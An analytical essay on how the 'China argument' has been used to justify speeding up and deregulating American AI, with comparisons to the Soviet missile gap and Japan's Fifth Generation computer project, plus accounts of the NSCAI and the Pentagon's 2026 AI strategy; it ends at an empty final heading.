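# China as a Reason to Speed Up American AI: How the Argument Works and What It Has Changed

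## The claim that America cannot slow down because of China

American officials, members of Congress and technology companies often argue that the United States must not slow, regulate or pause its work on artificial intelligence (AI), because China would then take the lead. They have used this "China argument" against proposals ranging from privacy rules and antitrust cases to a halt to building the most powerful systems.

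In May 2025, Vice President JD Vance told New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, on Douthat's podcast, that if the United States paused AI development to deal with safety, Americans might "find ourselves all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.," referring to the People's Republic of China. He did not rule out a pause, but he worried that China might not pause too. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes the remark as an example of the thinking it opposes.

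Democrats make the argument as well. Chuck Schumer, who leads his party in the Senate, has warned that "if America falls behind China on AI, we will fall behind everywhere."

In all these statements China serves as a foil, a rival that speakers name to make their own course look necessary by contrast. Calling China a foil leaves open whether the threat is real. A shopkeeper who tells the town council that a parking charge will drive customers to the mall has an interest in saying so, but may be right. Evidence about who profits from the China argument is a reason to check the speaker's claims, but showing that they are false takes evidence about Chinese models, chips and intentions. Critics of the argument mostly accept this. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a hostile history of the idea, grants that some of its advocates are true believers with legitimate concerns,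 while others want government contracts, looser regulation or a return on their investments.

### Where the argument came from

The American fear of losing an AI race to China took shape in 2017, when China's cabinet, the State Council, published its New Generation AI Development Plan. The plan aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. Washington was already coming to see China as a rival, and its National Security Strategy that year called the country a "strategic competitor". American defense circles took up the plan quickly. Booz Allen, a consultancy and defense contractor, and the think tank CSIS sponsored an article in The Atlantic that likened the coming contest to the space race. By October 2018, Wired had published an article about an "AI cold war". *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, He and Heeks's review of 62 academic publications and a selection of policy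 documents, traces the phrase to the Wired article.

The 2017 plan is good evidence that Beijing wanted to lead but much weaker evidence that it could, since a government can publish a target without having the means to reach it. Such language also has a domestic audience. Jinghan Zeng, a scholar cited by He and Heeks, argues that China's central government presents AI as a security matter to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public.

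American companies soon began using the rivalry to argue against restrictions. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified before the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He told the senators that if they restricted innovation in fields such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". Two years earlier, according to Transformer, he had jogged around Tiananmen Square while courting the Chinese government. His change of tone is evidence about his interests, but not about how good Chinese facial recognition was.

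### What people use it for

Zuckerberg was trying to prevent a rule, and the China argument is still commonly used to block rules. When Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing on AI in May 2025, he said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it and "not saddle AI developers with European style regulations". Supporters of a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws ran advertisements on the same theme.

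Others want money or permission to build. The day after attending Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page ad in The Washington Post telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had called for massive investment in AI infrastructure in the same newspaper in 2024.

Officials have also used the argument to speed up military work on AI. In 2019, Secretary of Defense Mark Esper cited China's ambitions when he asked technology companies to work with the armed forces on AI. According to Transformer, the Pentagon's annual request for AI money rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, though it is unclear from these figures alone how much of the increase was due to the China argument. Pete Hegseth, who now runs the department, has ordered that AI be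 added to a range of military systems because, he says, "speed wins".

Finally, officials use the argument to deflect calls for a pause. In September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies had called for a slower pace, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would cost America its edge over China, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was milder, saying that the companies should answer for what they create but that staying ahead of China was important. Both statements come from Reuters reports cited by Qi (2026) in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Bessent's position shows that a person can want to beat China and still want some rules.

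The China argument can also support new restrictions. Technology companies have cited China in favor of export controls, which legally limit the sale of advanced chips and chip-making equipment abroad.

### The five premises

The step from "China is a rival" to "so America must not adopt this restraint" is longer than it looks. It holds only if all of the following are true:

1. A lead in AI matters greatly.
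2. China is close and is trying to take the lead.
3. The proposed restraint would slow America materially.
4. China would not slow in return.
5. The loss from a smaller lead outweighs the risk that the restraint would reduce.

How much a lead matters depends on how powerful AI becomes. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration promised "broad economic and military benefits" to whoever has the largest AI ecosystem. On that view, AI resembles other large industries, and a government can weigh some loss of position against other goals, as it does with drugs or cars. Some heads of AI companies have claimed far more. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, summarizes their position as a claim that the leader in AI will control information, economic development and science, and that the shift may be irreversible. Strategists call such a lead a decisive strategic advantage,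 meaning that its holder could lastingly dominate all rivals. If a country could gain that advantage, very few other goals would outweigh it.

Arbel and Tokson expect any lead in AI to be short, because knowledge leaks quickly through publications, copying and staff who change employers. The exception is a lead whose holder uses it to disable the other country for good, by conquest or the threat of annihilation. They concede that superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could bring enormous advantages, but they reply that nobody yet knows how to keep such a system under control. They therefore object to the danger of superintelligence without disputing how much a country could gain from it.

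Vance himself told the radio host Glenn Beck that America leads China and that keeping its dominance will be critical in the coming years, according to The Blaze's *'Full pedal to the metal'*. The argument can hold while America is ahead, but it requires a lead small enough to lose and a rival that wants to close the gap. Chinese companies that cared mainly about cheap, widely used tools would be a different kind of competitor from companies trying to build the world's most capable model.

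Whether a restraint slows America depends on the restraint, and speakers are often careless about the difference. A lobbyist who complained that "a fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down" was at least describing a mechanism, because fifty sets of rules cost more to follow than one. A duty to report safety tests to the government is a much smaller restraint than a moratorium, yet speakers use the China argument against both, often in the same words.

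A Microsoft executive stated the premise about China's response most plainly, telling Vox that they did not believe "for a moment" that Chinese institutions would slow down simply because Americans had decided to. One serious reason to agree is that China is adding electricity generation much faster than the United States. A slowdown now would therefore require Beijing to accept a limit just as its advantages are becoming clear, as *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* argues in The Brussels Times.

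But China could slow down for reasons other than goodwill. It could restrain its own companies because it fears disorder at home. Nonzero's *Fear not the Chinese bots* cites draft Chinese AI rules that were stricter than anything then under discussion in the West, though it acknowledges that their purpose may have been central control of research more than a slower pace. China could also sign an agreement. Or its companies could slow down involuntarily, because they learn so much from American models and would have less to learn from if American releases were fewer or later. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* uses this last mechanism to dispute the common intuition that China would carry on and overtake the United States.

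The last premise compares two risks, as Hegseth does when he says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Alignment means getting AI systems to act as people intend. His position is stronger than critics sometimes allow, because it does not depend on certainty. Suppose that falling behind China and a catastrophic AI accident would be equally bad. A safety rule is then a mistake if it raises the chance of falling behind by more than it lowers the chance of the accident, even if both chances are small. The same comparison favors the rule if it lowers the chance of the accident by more, so estimating only the danger from China is not enough. Nonzero adds that going fast could be a mistake even for someone who cares mainly about the rivalry, because America would lose to China if hasty use of AI threw American society into chaos while China stayed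 stable.

A hypothetical case shows how much the argument depends on each premise. Suppose Congress considers a bill requiring companies to test every new frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) for a month before release. A senator objects that the law would let China take the lead.

- If a month's lead brings no lasting benefit, the country gives up little.
- If China is five years behind, it cannot use the month to catch up.
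- If engineers can run the tests while they train the next model, the law hardly delays anything.
- If Chinese companies must wait a month as well, or depend on American releases to improve their own models, the gap stays about where it was.
- If the tests would catch a model able to help an attacker shut down the power grid, the month may be worth its price.

Any one of these defeats the senator's objection. The law might still be bad, because the tests are useless or the paperwork ruins small companies, but China would no longer be the reason to reject it.

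Real debates can skip a premise. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* is a satirical dialogue in which one speaker proposes talks with Beijing on a mutual, enforceable pause, and the other keeps replying that a unilateral pause would let China destroy America. The second speaker assumes that China will not slow down, even though the proposal is for both countries to pause. A better objection would be that Beijing would refuse, or sign and cheat. That may be right, but it needs evidence about treaties and inspection, not just a general warning about China.

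### Securitization, threat inflation and the security dilemma

In international relations, securitization means presenting an ordinary policy question as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures become acceptable. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. Werner applies it to Altman's 2024 article in The Washington Post.

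First, someone with standing, in this case the head of a leading AI company, says that the survival of something is at stake. Altman said "we", which Werner reads as covering both the United States and Altman himself, so that the interests of a country and of a company merge. Then an audience has to accept the claim. The audience that matters is the one able to grant what the speaker wants, here the officials responsible for national security and regulation. If they accept the claim, large public support for the data centers and power plants that AI companies need, which was hard to justify before, becomes legitimate or even urgent. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, thinks Washington usually accepts such claims. She told Transformer that the city has an open secret: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

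The term "securitization" describes a process, whether or not the danger is real. He and Heeks list respectable reasons for treating AI as a security matter: most AI advances have both civilian and military uses, software is harder to contain within borders than missiles are, and governments are spending heavily on military AI.

Threat inflation means presenting a danger as greater than the available evidence supports. A person can do it in good faith, and some of the scholars whom He and Heeks review think that many who talk of an AI cold war believe what they say. The standard precedents are the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" of the original Cold War, American fears of Soviet superiority that later proved unfounded. To show that a speaker inflated a threat, a critic has to compare the claim with what people could have known at the time, and in AI such comparisons quickly go out of date.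 The review includes a 2024 count of 61 notable machine-learning models from the United States and 15 from China. Early in 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed on a par with some leading American models, and a warning that had looked inflated against the 2024 count then looked much less so.

The security dilemma concerns the argument's effect on the rival. One state takes a measure it regards as defensive, another sees a threat and responds in kind, and the first takes the response as proof that it was right to worry. Both end up less safe, though neither wanted a fight. Werner finds this pattern in the chip trade. Washington restricted exports of advanced chips to protect its lead. Beijing restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two materials that chipmakers need, and in May 2024 announced a $47.5 billion fund for its own chip industry. She also points out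 that Chinese leaders can read the argument in American newspapers. If they come to believe that whoever falls behind in AI faces permanent subjection, their sensible course is to catch up by any means, or to stop everyone by cutting off the supply of advanced chips, which puts Taiwan in danger.

The theory assumes that both sides mainly want to be safe. Supporters of the China argument can answer that a government bent on dominance would press ahead whatever Washington did, so American restraint would achieve nothing. Even restraint can look hostile to China. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for AI companies to slow their advance and, alongside that, for tighter export controls on China. Chinese experts told Qi that the Americans who wanted to slow down and those who refused to shared the goal of containing China.

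## Two earlier rivals: Soviet missiles and Japanese computers

Twice before, Americans argued that a rival's technology forced them to hurry, and both times the rival's real strength later became known. The first scare, over the missile gap with the Soviet Union, lasted from 1957 to 1961. In the early 1980s, a Japanese government project raised fears that Japan would take over computing.

### The missile gap

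In the summer of 1957 the Soviet Union launched the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that can carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. Two months later it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. That December the American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs ready for use sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961. In a review preserved in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), the analyst Howard Stoertz judged this the greatest overestimate of the period.

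Later forecasts were lower but still far too high. Major General James Walsh, the Air Force's intelligence chief, made one in November 1959, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) reprints the figures for September 1961, which came after spy satellites had begun to photograph the likely missile areas.

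| Date | Who made the estimate | Soviet ICBM force around mid-1961 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Intelligence agencies jointly | 500 missiles | CIA |
| November 1959 | Air Force intelligence chief | About 250 missiles, 185 of them on launchers | Weapons and Warfare |
| February 1960 | Intelligence agencies jointly | 140–200 launchers | CIA |
| September 1961 | Intelligence agencies jointly | 10–25 launchers | State Department |
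| September 1961 | Air Force, dissenting | About 50 launchers | State Department |

Even the figure of 10 to 25 was somewhat high, and the agencies later lowered it again.

The analysts went wrong because they could track the Soviet test flights, which showed that the missile worked, but could not see into the factories or search most of the Soviet Union. Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that drafted the estimates, wrote in February 1961 that the evidence on production and deployment was "fragmentary and equivocal". He would have preferred to give no numbers, but his board gave them because defense planners needed them and because he regarded the ICBM as the one threat for which the United States had no answer.

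The analysts also reasoned that a lack of firm evidence of missile sites did not mean there were no sites. That was fair, given how little they could see, but it meant that searches that found nothing did little to lower the estimate. They filled gaps in the evidence with what they thought a capable and ambitious Soviet government would do.

The estimates were secret, but their gist became public. Both critics and defenders of President Eisenhower's administration publicly used them to compare the Soviet force that analysts expected with the one America planned. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. In July of that year the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, briefed him and Lyndon Johnson on the differing estimates, according to Military Wiki, a volunteer-written encyclopedia. This briefing is weak evidence that Kennedy knew the gap was false, because on election day the agencies' joint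 forecast was still close to 140–200 launchers.

The armed services had money at stake. Weapons and Warfare calls Walsh the worst offender among officers who used the scare to enlarge the Pentagon's budget. An internal CIA history (1975) dates the agencies' dispute over the size and pace of the Soviet program to the estimates of late 1959. From then on, the Air Force's representative often dissented in favor of higher estimates, and the Army's in favor of lower ones. The Air Force stood to operate many of the missiles America would build in response, so its dissents matched its interests, though this does not prove that any particular officer was insincere.

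In January 1961 Kennedy's new secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, and his deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, went through the photographs from the Corona spy satellites themselves. Gilpatric firmly believed in the missile gap. The Soviet launchers were large and should have been easy to spot, but the two men found none, and in February McNamara said there was no evidence of a large Soviet building effort. More satellite flights that summer, and documents from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer spying for the West, supported this conclusion. Even then the official estimates took months to change, because the new material "jarred so much with prior expectations".

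By September the analysts' explanation was that the first Soviet ICBM was powerful but cumbersome, and that in about 1958 Soviet leaders had apparently decided to deploy only a few while they developed a better one.

The Soviet threat was nevertheless real. The September estimate put the number of Soviet medium-range missile launchers at 250 to 300, most of them within range of NATO targets in Europe. Analysts had been about right about this force before the new evidence came in. But the claim that America was behind in ICBMs was false. Soviet propaganda had encouraged Americans to overrate the Soviet long-range force. By 1959, according to Weapons and Warfare, America had a growing lead in ICBMs.

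Whether the American spending was useful depends on what it bought. American nuclear forces were on "soft" bases, which a surprise attack could destroy, and the agencies expected this danger to pass as missiles in hardened sites came into service. Hardening would have been useful against any sizeable Soviet force, and in September 1961 the analysts still believed that Moscow wanted several hundred ICBM launchers within a few years. Missiles bought only to match a Soviet force that did not exist are harder to justify. Either kind of spending could also intensify the arms race, since the estimate listed the growing number of hardened American sites among the factors that would shape Soviet plans.

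### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project in 1982 as a ten-year program. Its engineers set out to build machines that could reason with knowledge as well as calculate. They chose logic programming, in which a programmer supplies facts and rules and the computer works out what follows. For example, a computer given the rule that all birds lay eggs and the fact that a robin is a bird can infer that robins lay eggs. The machines were meant to do this quickly by running many processors in parallel.

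In 1983 Edward Feigenbaum, a leading American AI researcher, and the science writer Pamela McCorduck published a book arguing that Japan was about to take the lead in another American invention. *The fifth generation* (Feigenbaum and McCorduck, 1984), a magazine version of their argument, opened with Sun Tzu's *The Art of War* and noted that the officers of the Japanese Imperial Navy had memorized it.

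John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, had visited the project and was unconvinced. His draft review of the book, SAILDART's *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983), describes about 40 engineers, all under 35, on three-year loans from Japanese computer companies. When he asked who was working on common-sense reasoning, his own field, the answer was "no-one". He expected the parallel logic machines to succeed, since building them was straightforward engineering, but he doubted the larger goal because it needed scientific discoveries that nobody could schedule. He also complained of "apocalyptic language" in which only one country's computer industry could survive.

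Robert Cooper, the director of the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, did not think the Japanese project was a major threat either. He thought Japan mainly wanted machine translation, according to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding. But he found the project useful as "a potent political lever" for getting new money for American computer research.

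Drafts of DARPA's proposal show how easily one rival could replace another. In September 1982 Robert Kahn, who ran the agency's computing office, justified the proposal by competition with Japan and described AI as "the last bastion of U.S. leadership in the computer field". By May 1983 his draft cited the Soviet Union instead, but the three main fields he wanted to fund (chips, computer design and AI) had not changed. The summary of the published plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), justified the program by military needs and did not name Japan. It promised a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for pilots and a system to help manage a carrier group's battles.

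In Congress, though, Japan was the program's strongest selling point, and Roland and Shiman observe that it was the part of the case Kahn and Cooper believed least. Others were sincerely worried about Japan, including Michael Dertouzos, the director of MIT's computer science laboratory, who was calling and writing to company presidents in alarm, and Richard DeLauer, Cooper's superior at the Pentagon. Gizmodo's *DARPA Tried to Build Skynet in the 1980s* argues that many Cold War hawks cared mainly about the Soviet military threat and saw Japan as almost a side issue. They could support the program without accepting any claims about Japanese computers.

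DARPA budgeted $50 million for the first year, $95 million for the second and $150 million for the third. Between 1983 and 1993 it spent an extra $1 billion on the effort.

Industry organized its own response. In early 1982 William Norris, chairman of the computer maker Control Data, brought 18 industry leaders together in Orlando. They founded the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), through which competing companies would jointly fund research and share the patents. It opened in September 1983 with 19 members and invested $300 million over the next eight years. IBM and AT&T stayed out, possibly because recent antitrust cases had made them wary. To protect such consortia, Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act in 1984, which cut companies' liability for damages in antitrust cases over joint research by two-thirds. More than 173 consortia had registered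 by 1991.

The Japanese project ended about as McCarthy had expected. It cost ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and employed around 100 young engineers, according to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993). They built parallel machines that ran logic programs, and their work advanced the study of logic programming, but the project failed commercially. Japanese executives told The New York Times that it had trained hundreds, perhaps thousands, of engineers in advanced computer science.

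Japan was a serious competitor. It had overtaken the United States in memory chips in about a decade, and it led the world in making cars. Americans were wrong to expect the same success in AI, where the Japanese project depended on ideas that nobody had yet had. DARPA's extra billion dollars was more than twice the project's entire cost, though the American program was broader.

Roland and Shiman conclude that Strategic Computing never achieved machine intelligence but had some remarkable technical successes. Its managers dropped the weak parts and carried the strong ones into a new program for high-performance computing. In *ARPA and SCI*, a review of their book, Gwern also finds the results mixed and suggests that many of the goals were premature.

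The program may also have backed the wrong machines. In a 1984 Pentagon advisory report, the computer scientist Frederick Brooks recommended powerful microcomputers, which the market was already improving. Roland and Shiman think he foresaw an important line of development that Strategic Computing neither anticipated nor led. That weakens the claim that America needed the program to stay ahead, even if much of the research was good.

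### Acting on a wrong estimate

Spending on a threat that turns out smaller than expected can still have been the right decision. Suppose a planner in 1960 gave the forecast of 140 to 200 Soviet launchers only one chance in ten of being right. If it was right, a surprise attack might destroy the forces meant to deter it. Even at those odds, paying to protect the bases made sense. Satellites later found almost no launchers, but that did not make the spending a mistake, any more than buying fire insurance is a mistake if the house never burns down. In his note, Kent makes a similar case for the estimates themselves, arguing that his board had to put a number on a grave danger before it had good evidence.

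This is a strong defense of a decision, but it does not excuse presenting a one-in-ten danger as a fact. It also works only for people who thought the danger was worth insuring against. Cooper did not think Japan was a major threat, so he would have to defend Strategic Computing on its military merits, as his agency did in its published plan.

Uncertainty is also a reason to gather better information. Within a year, the Corona satellites largely settled an argument about Soviet missiles that had run since 1957, and McCarthy learned a good deal about Japan's Fifth Generation project from one visit.

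### Where the comparison with China breaks down

The Soviet Union could hide its missiles, but Chinese AI companies sell their products and publish many of their models, so American researchers can run them and compare them with American systems. Chinese military systems, unreleased models and the government's intentions are harder to see, and claims about those deserve more of the caution that the missile estimates needed.

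Even when people can observe a rival's progress, they still have to agree on what to measure. James Lewis of the think tank CEPA points out that in earlier arms races anyone with good intelligence could count battleships or missiles. For AI there are so many statistics that "an artful selection can present whatever story one wants". He considers companies' revenue and market share the most reliable measures.

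The Japanese case is closer to the Chinese one in this respect. McCarthy could visit and ask questions, but the alarm spread anyway because people disagreed about how much the technology would eventually be able to do. Forecasts about more powerful AI have the same weakness today, whichever country builds it. But in 1983 the Japanese had a plan and a few dozen engineers, while Chinese companies already have competitive products, even if Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, places China behind in advanced chips and the best models. Japan was also an American ally, and the United States would have lost sales and jobs by falling behind it. Because China is a military rival, supporters of the China argument can claim that much more is at stake.

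The earlier scares led mostly to spending, and some of it was useful even though the rival was weaker than feared. If the China argument stops a rule and China turns out to be further behind than the argument's supporters said, the United States will have gone without the rule's protection and gained only whatever came from moving faster. The closest precedent in these two cases is the 1984 antitrust law, in which Congress loosened a restraint only for joint research.

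## Military AI: from the National Security Commission to the Pentagon's 2026 strategy

In November 2017 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google who chaired a board of outsiders advising the Pentagon on innovation, told a conference in Washington how soon China meant to lead in AI. "By 2020 they will have caught up," he said. By 2025 the Chinese would be better than the Americans, and by 2030 they would dominate the industry. Defense One's headline, *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017), presented the 2025 date as his own forecast.

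The transcript, CNAS's *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017), shows that Schmidt was summarizing the plan China's government had published in July rather than giving his own view. When an audience member asked for that view, he said he assumed the American lead would last another five years, after which the two countries would possibly be level. He found it hard to see how China could have passed the United States by then.

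China missed the first two dates, at least for AI as a whole. In 2021 a commission that Schmidt chaired still treated America as the leader, and Ferguson still placed China behind in 2026. Schmidt was right that China would catch up quickly, but his guess of parity around 2022 also looks early, since DeepSeek's R1, which showed how close China had come, did not appear until early 2025.

Schmidt wanted more federal money for basic research and easier immigration for scientists. He was open about his company's interest in easier immigration, saying of Iran's computer scientists, "I want them working for Alphabet and Google." He compared the moment to Sputnik and said he did not care whether the country acted out of fear or a wish to lead. Robert Cooper had used Japan in a similar way without much believing in the threat, but nothing in Schmidt's remarks suggests he doubted the threat from China.

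### The National Security Commission on AI

In August 2018 Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) through the annual defense policy act. Schmidt became its chair, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, its vice chair. According to the *Preface* to the commission's final report, the law required it to study how America could keep its technological advantage, as well as the ethics and risks of military AI.

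Congressional committees and their leaders chose 12 of the 15 members, and cabinet secretaries chose the other three, according to NSCAI's published list. Besides Schmidt, the members included Andy Jassy, who ran Amazon Web Services; Safra Catz, who ran Oracle; Eric Horvitz, a senior scientist at Microsoft; and Andrew Moore, who led AI work in Google's cloud business. These five came from four companies that sell computing services to the government. Others came from universities, venture capital and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

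Transformer calls the commission "stacked with industry insiders". Congress could reply that it needed people who had built the technology, and that in 2018 many of them worked for these companies. Some of the commission's advice did suit the companies. For example, it wanted the government to give researchers shared access to cloud computing, which cloud companies might well have sold. But the commission's leaders also worried that only a few big companies and powerful states would be able to afford the largest breakthroughs, which suggests that they didn't care only about those companies.

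The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, had to sue in 2019 to get the commission's records. That December a federal judge ruled that the Freedom of Information Act applied to the commission, and in June 2020 he ruled that it also had to follow the federal advisory committee law, which requires open meetings. In its final report, the commission listed transparency as one of its two guiding principles and counted five public sessions, more than 2,500 pages released under the Freedom of Information Act and more than 700 pages of drafts posted for comment.

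### What it asked for, and what it got

The commission published its 752-page final report on March 1, 2021. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work wrote that America was not prepared to defend itself or compete in AI, and that it "must win" the AI competition with China. They wanted the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025. They asked for $40 billion to expand federal AI research and open it to more people, and perhaps $35 billion to rebuild American chip manufacturing. They added that fear of deficits should not prevent this spending.

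The full list of requests was longer. Federal Budget IQ's *AI Commission Makes Bold Funding Recommendations* (2021) put the total at more than $170 billion over several years. These are some of the items:

| Purpose | Fiscal 2022 | Later years |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon research and development | $8 billion | None listed |
| Grants for chip factories | $15 billion | None listed |
| Increase in civilian AI research | $2 billion | $60 billion |
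| A new National Technology Foundation | $1.03 billion | $50 billion |
| AI test bed at NIST, the federal standards agency | $25 million | None listed |
| Testing by third parties, also under NIST | $1 million | None listed |

The sums for civilian research fit a plan in the draft, reported by Federal News Network, to double federal spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in fiscal 2026. The two testing items equal about one dollar for every $300 of Pentagon research. The Pentagon also tests its own systems, so the commission expected more testing than these items cover, but the ratio suggests where the commission saw the shortage.

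Congress took up the commission's cheaper ideas first, putting several of its interim recommendations into the defense policy act for 2021. For instance, the act created a group of senior officials to steer work on emerging technology, similar to one the commission had requested, according to Marine Corps Times' *Wakeup call report calls for massive AI investments to counter China* (2021). Of the expensive proposals, funding for chips fared best. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided about $52 billion for the semiconductor industry, more than the commission had suggested. The commission deserves only part of the credit, since the pandemic had left American carmakers short of chips and many others were lobbying for the money.

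At a House hearing on the report that March, nobody asked directly about the total. Federal Budget IQ found the two subcommittees sympathetic but advised readers to treat the total as "aspirational".

That was a good description of what happened to military AI. The Pentagon's request for AI money more than doubled between 2021 and 2024, to $1.8 billion, but that was still less than a quarter of the $8 billion a year that the commission wanted for military research. The comparison is rough because such totals depend on what the Pentagon counts as AI. Still, the shortfall fits badly with Samm Sacks's remark about what the word China can get done in Washington, since the commission attached the word to nearly everything it asked for.

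### Palantir and Scale AI

Two companies that sell AI to the armed forces pressed for larger budgets. Alex Karp, the head of the software company Palantir, argued that either "we own AI" or China and Russia will. Alexandr Wang, then at Scale AI, told a House Armed Services subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, and that the country that integrated new technology into its military fastest would win.

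According to Transformer, Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale received a $249 million deal from the Pentagon in 2022. Wang gave that testimony in July 2023, after Scale's deal, so the dates do not suggest that his warnings produced it. The Pentagon may also have bought the two companies' products because they were useful. Still, the contracts show that both men stood to gain if Congress believed them, which is a reason to ask for the evidence behind a figure like "three times as much".

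### Altman's Chinese "Manhattan Project"

In April 2026 The New Yorker reported that, from 2017 on, Sam Altman of OpenAI had told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and the Manhattan Project was the crash program that built the first atomic bombs. Altman said that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government money to keep up. An official who checked the claim about China was not impressed.

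When officials asked Altman how he knew, he answered, "I've heard things," according to a summary of the article in Futurism's *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched "Insane" Plan*. One official who looked into the claim concluded that it "was just being used as a sales pitch". *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) adds that the intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a program.

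The New Yorker also reported that in 2017 OpenAI's leaders discussed playing world powers, including China and Russia, against one another to raise money. According to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders*, OpenAI called that description "ridiculous" and said that people had only informally discussed ideas for encouraging countries to cooperate. That denial does not address what Altman told the intelligence officials.

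The official's judgment is one person's view of Altman's motives, and Altman may have believed a rumor. The agencies could also have missed a secret program. But anyone who wanted to warn officials about Chinese ambitions could have cited China's published plan. Claiming that China had a crash program for AGI on the basis of having "heard things" is threat inflation, whether or not Altman was sincere. Outsiders could not check the claim at the time because he made it in private to people who work in secret.

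### The 2026 memorandum

On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth, who runs what the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed a six-page AI strategy. It was one of three memoranda on AI, data and innovation that he issued that day, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's guide for contractors, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). Three days later he promoted the program in a speech at SpaceX.

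The Department of War's (2026) strategy starts seven projects, each with a single leader, and requires a first demonstration of each within six months. In Swarm Forge, elite units work with technology companies to find new ways of fighting with AI and against it. Agent Network develops AI agents to help run battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. Open Arsenal is meant to turn intelligence about enemy equipment into weapons "in hours not years". GenAI.mil gives commercial models to the department's three million soldiers and civilians, and another project builds agents for office work.

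Hegseth also changes how the department buys AI and decides what is safe to use:

- The department's AI office must arrange for the newest commercial models to be in use within 30 days of their public release, and buyers must treat this as a primary criterion.
- A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute. Hegseth's list of possible blockers includes testing, evaluation and certification.
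- Anyone who refuses the AI office's request for data must justify the refusal within seven days.
- Within 180 days, contracts for AI services must allow "any lawful use".
- Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a review of their funding.

The memorandum contains no overall budget. Hegseth says he will draw on the One Big Beautiful Bill, the 2025 tax and spending law, and on a reserve in the department's budget. He also counts on the hundreds of billions of dollars that private companies are investing in AI.

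The 2026 strategy does not mention China by name. Hegseth writes of "adversaries", "the enemy" and an "AI arms race", and says the United States already leads in bringing AI into its forces. Schmidt and Work had described the rival they wanted to beat, but by 2026 the head of the Pentagon could treat the race as a given without saying who else was in it or, in the unclassified text, how fast they were moving.

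Hegseth's main claim is that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future and "therefore speed wins". This reasoning leaves out reliability, because the side that wins a race to field useful weapons is the one whose weapons work. He orders measurements of how fast projects deploy, how much people use them, how they affect missions and whether models answer objectively, but not of how often or how badly systems fail. A project leader who reports every month on speed, and not on errors, has an incentive to put speed ahead of reliability.

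In the most disputed sentence, Hegseth says that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". He is surely right about some systems. If a model that summarizes supply reports sometimes leaves out a detail, waiting a year for a better one could do more harm than the omissions. The answer may be different for a system that selects targets, or one that an enemy could trick into firing on friendly troops. Hegseth answers the question in advance for every system and tells officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". This is securitization, except that Hegseth can already order the exceptional measures himself.

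The commission had used similar language five years earlier. *AI and Warfare*, NSCAI's summary of one chapter of its report, warned of "the risk of not pivoting fast enough" and told defense leaders to "accept higher uncertainty and risk in pursuing new technologies". But an official can accept risk in pursuing a technology by funding ten research projects and expecting six to fail, which loses money. Hegseth's sentence also covers systems that troops already use, where failure can kill people.

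The contract rule soon led to a dispute with one supplier, Anthropic, which wanted exceptions to the lawful use of its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. After months of negotiations failed, Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, according to an Anthropic statement quoted in Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman answers questions on new Pentagon deal*. There is a good argument that elected governments, not software companies, should decide how an army fights. That argument is stronger when the government keeps its own safeguards, and Hegseth was making those easier to waive.

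### The case for speed

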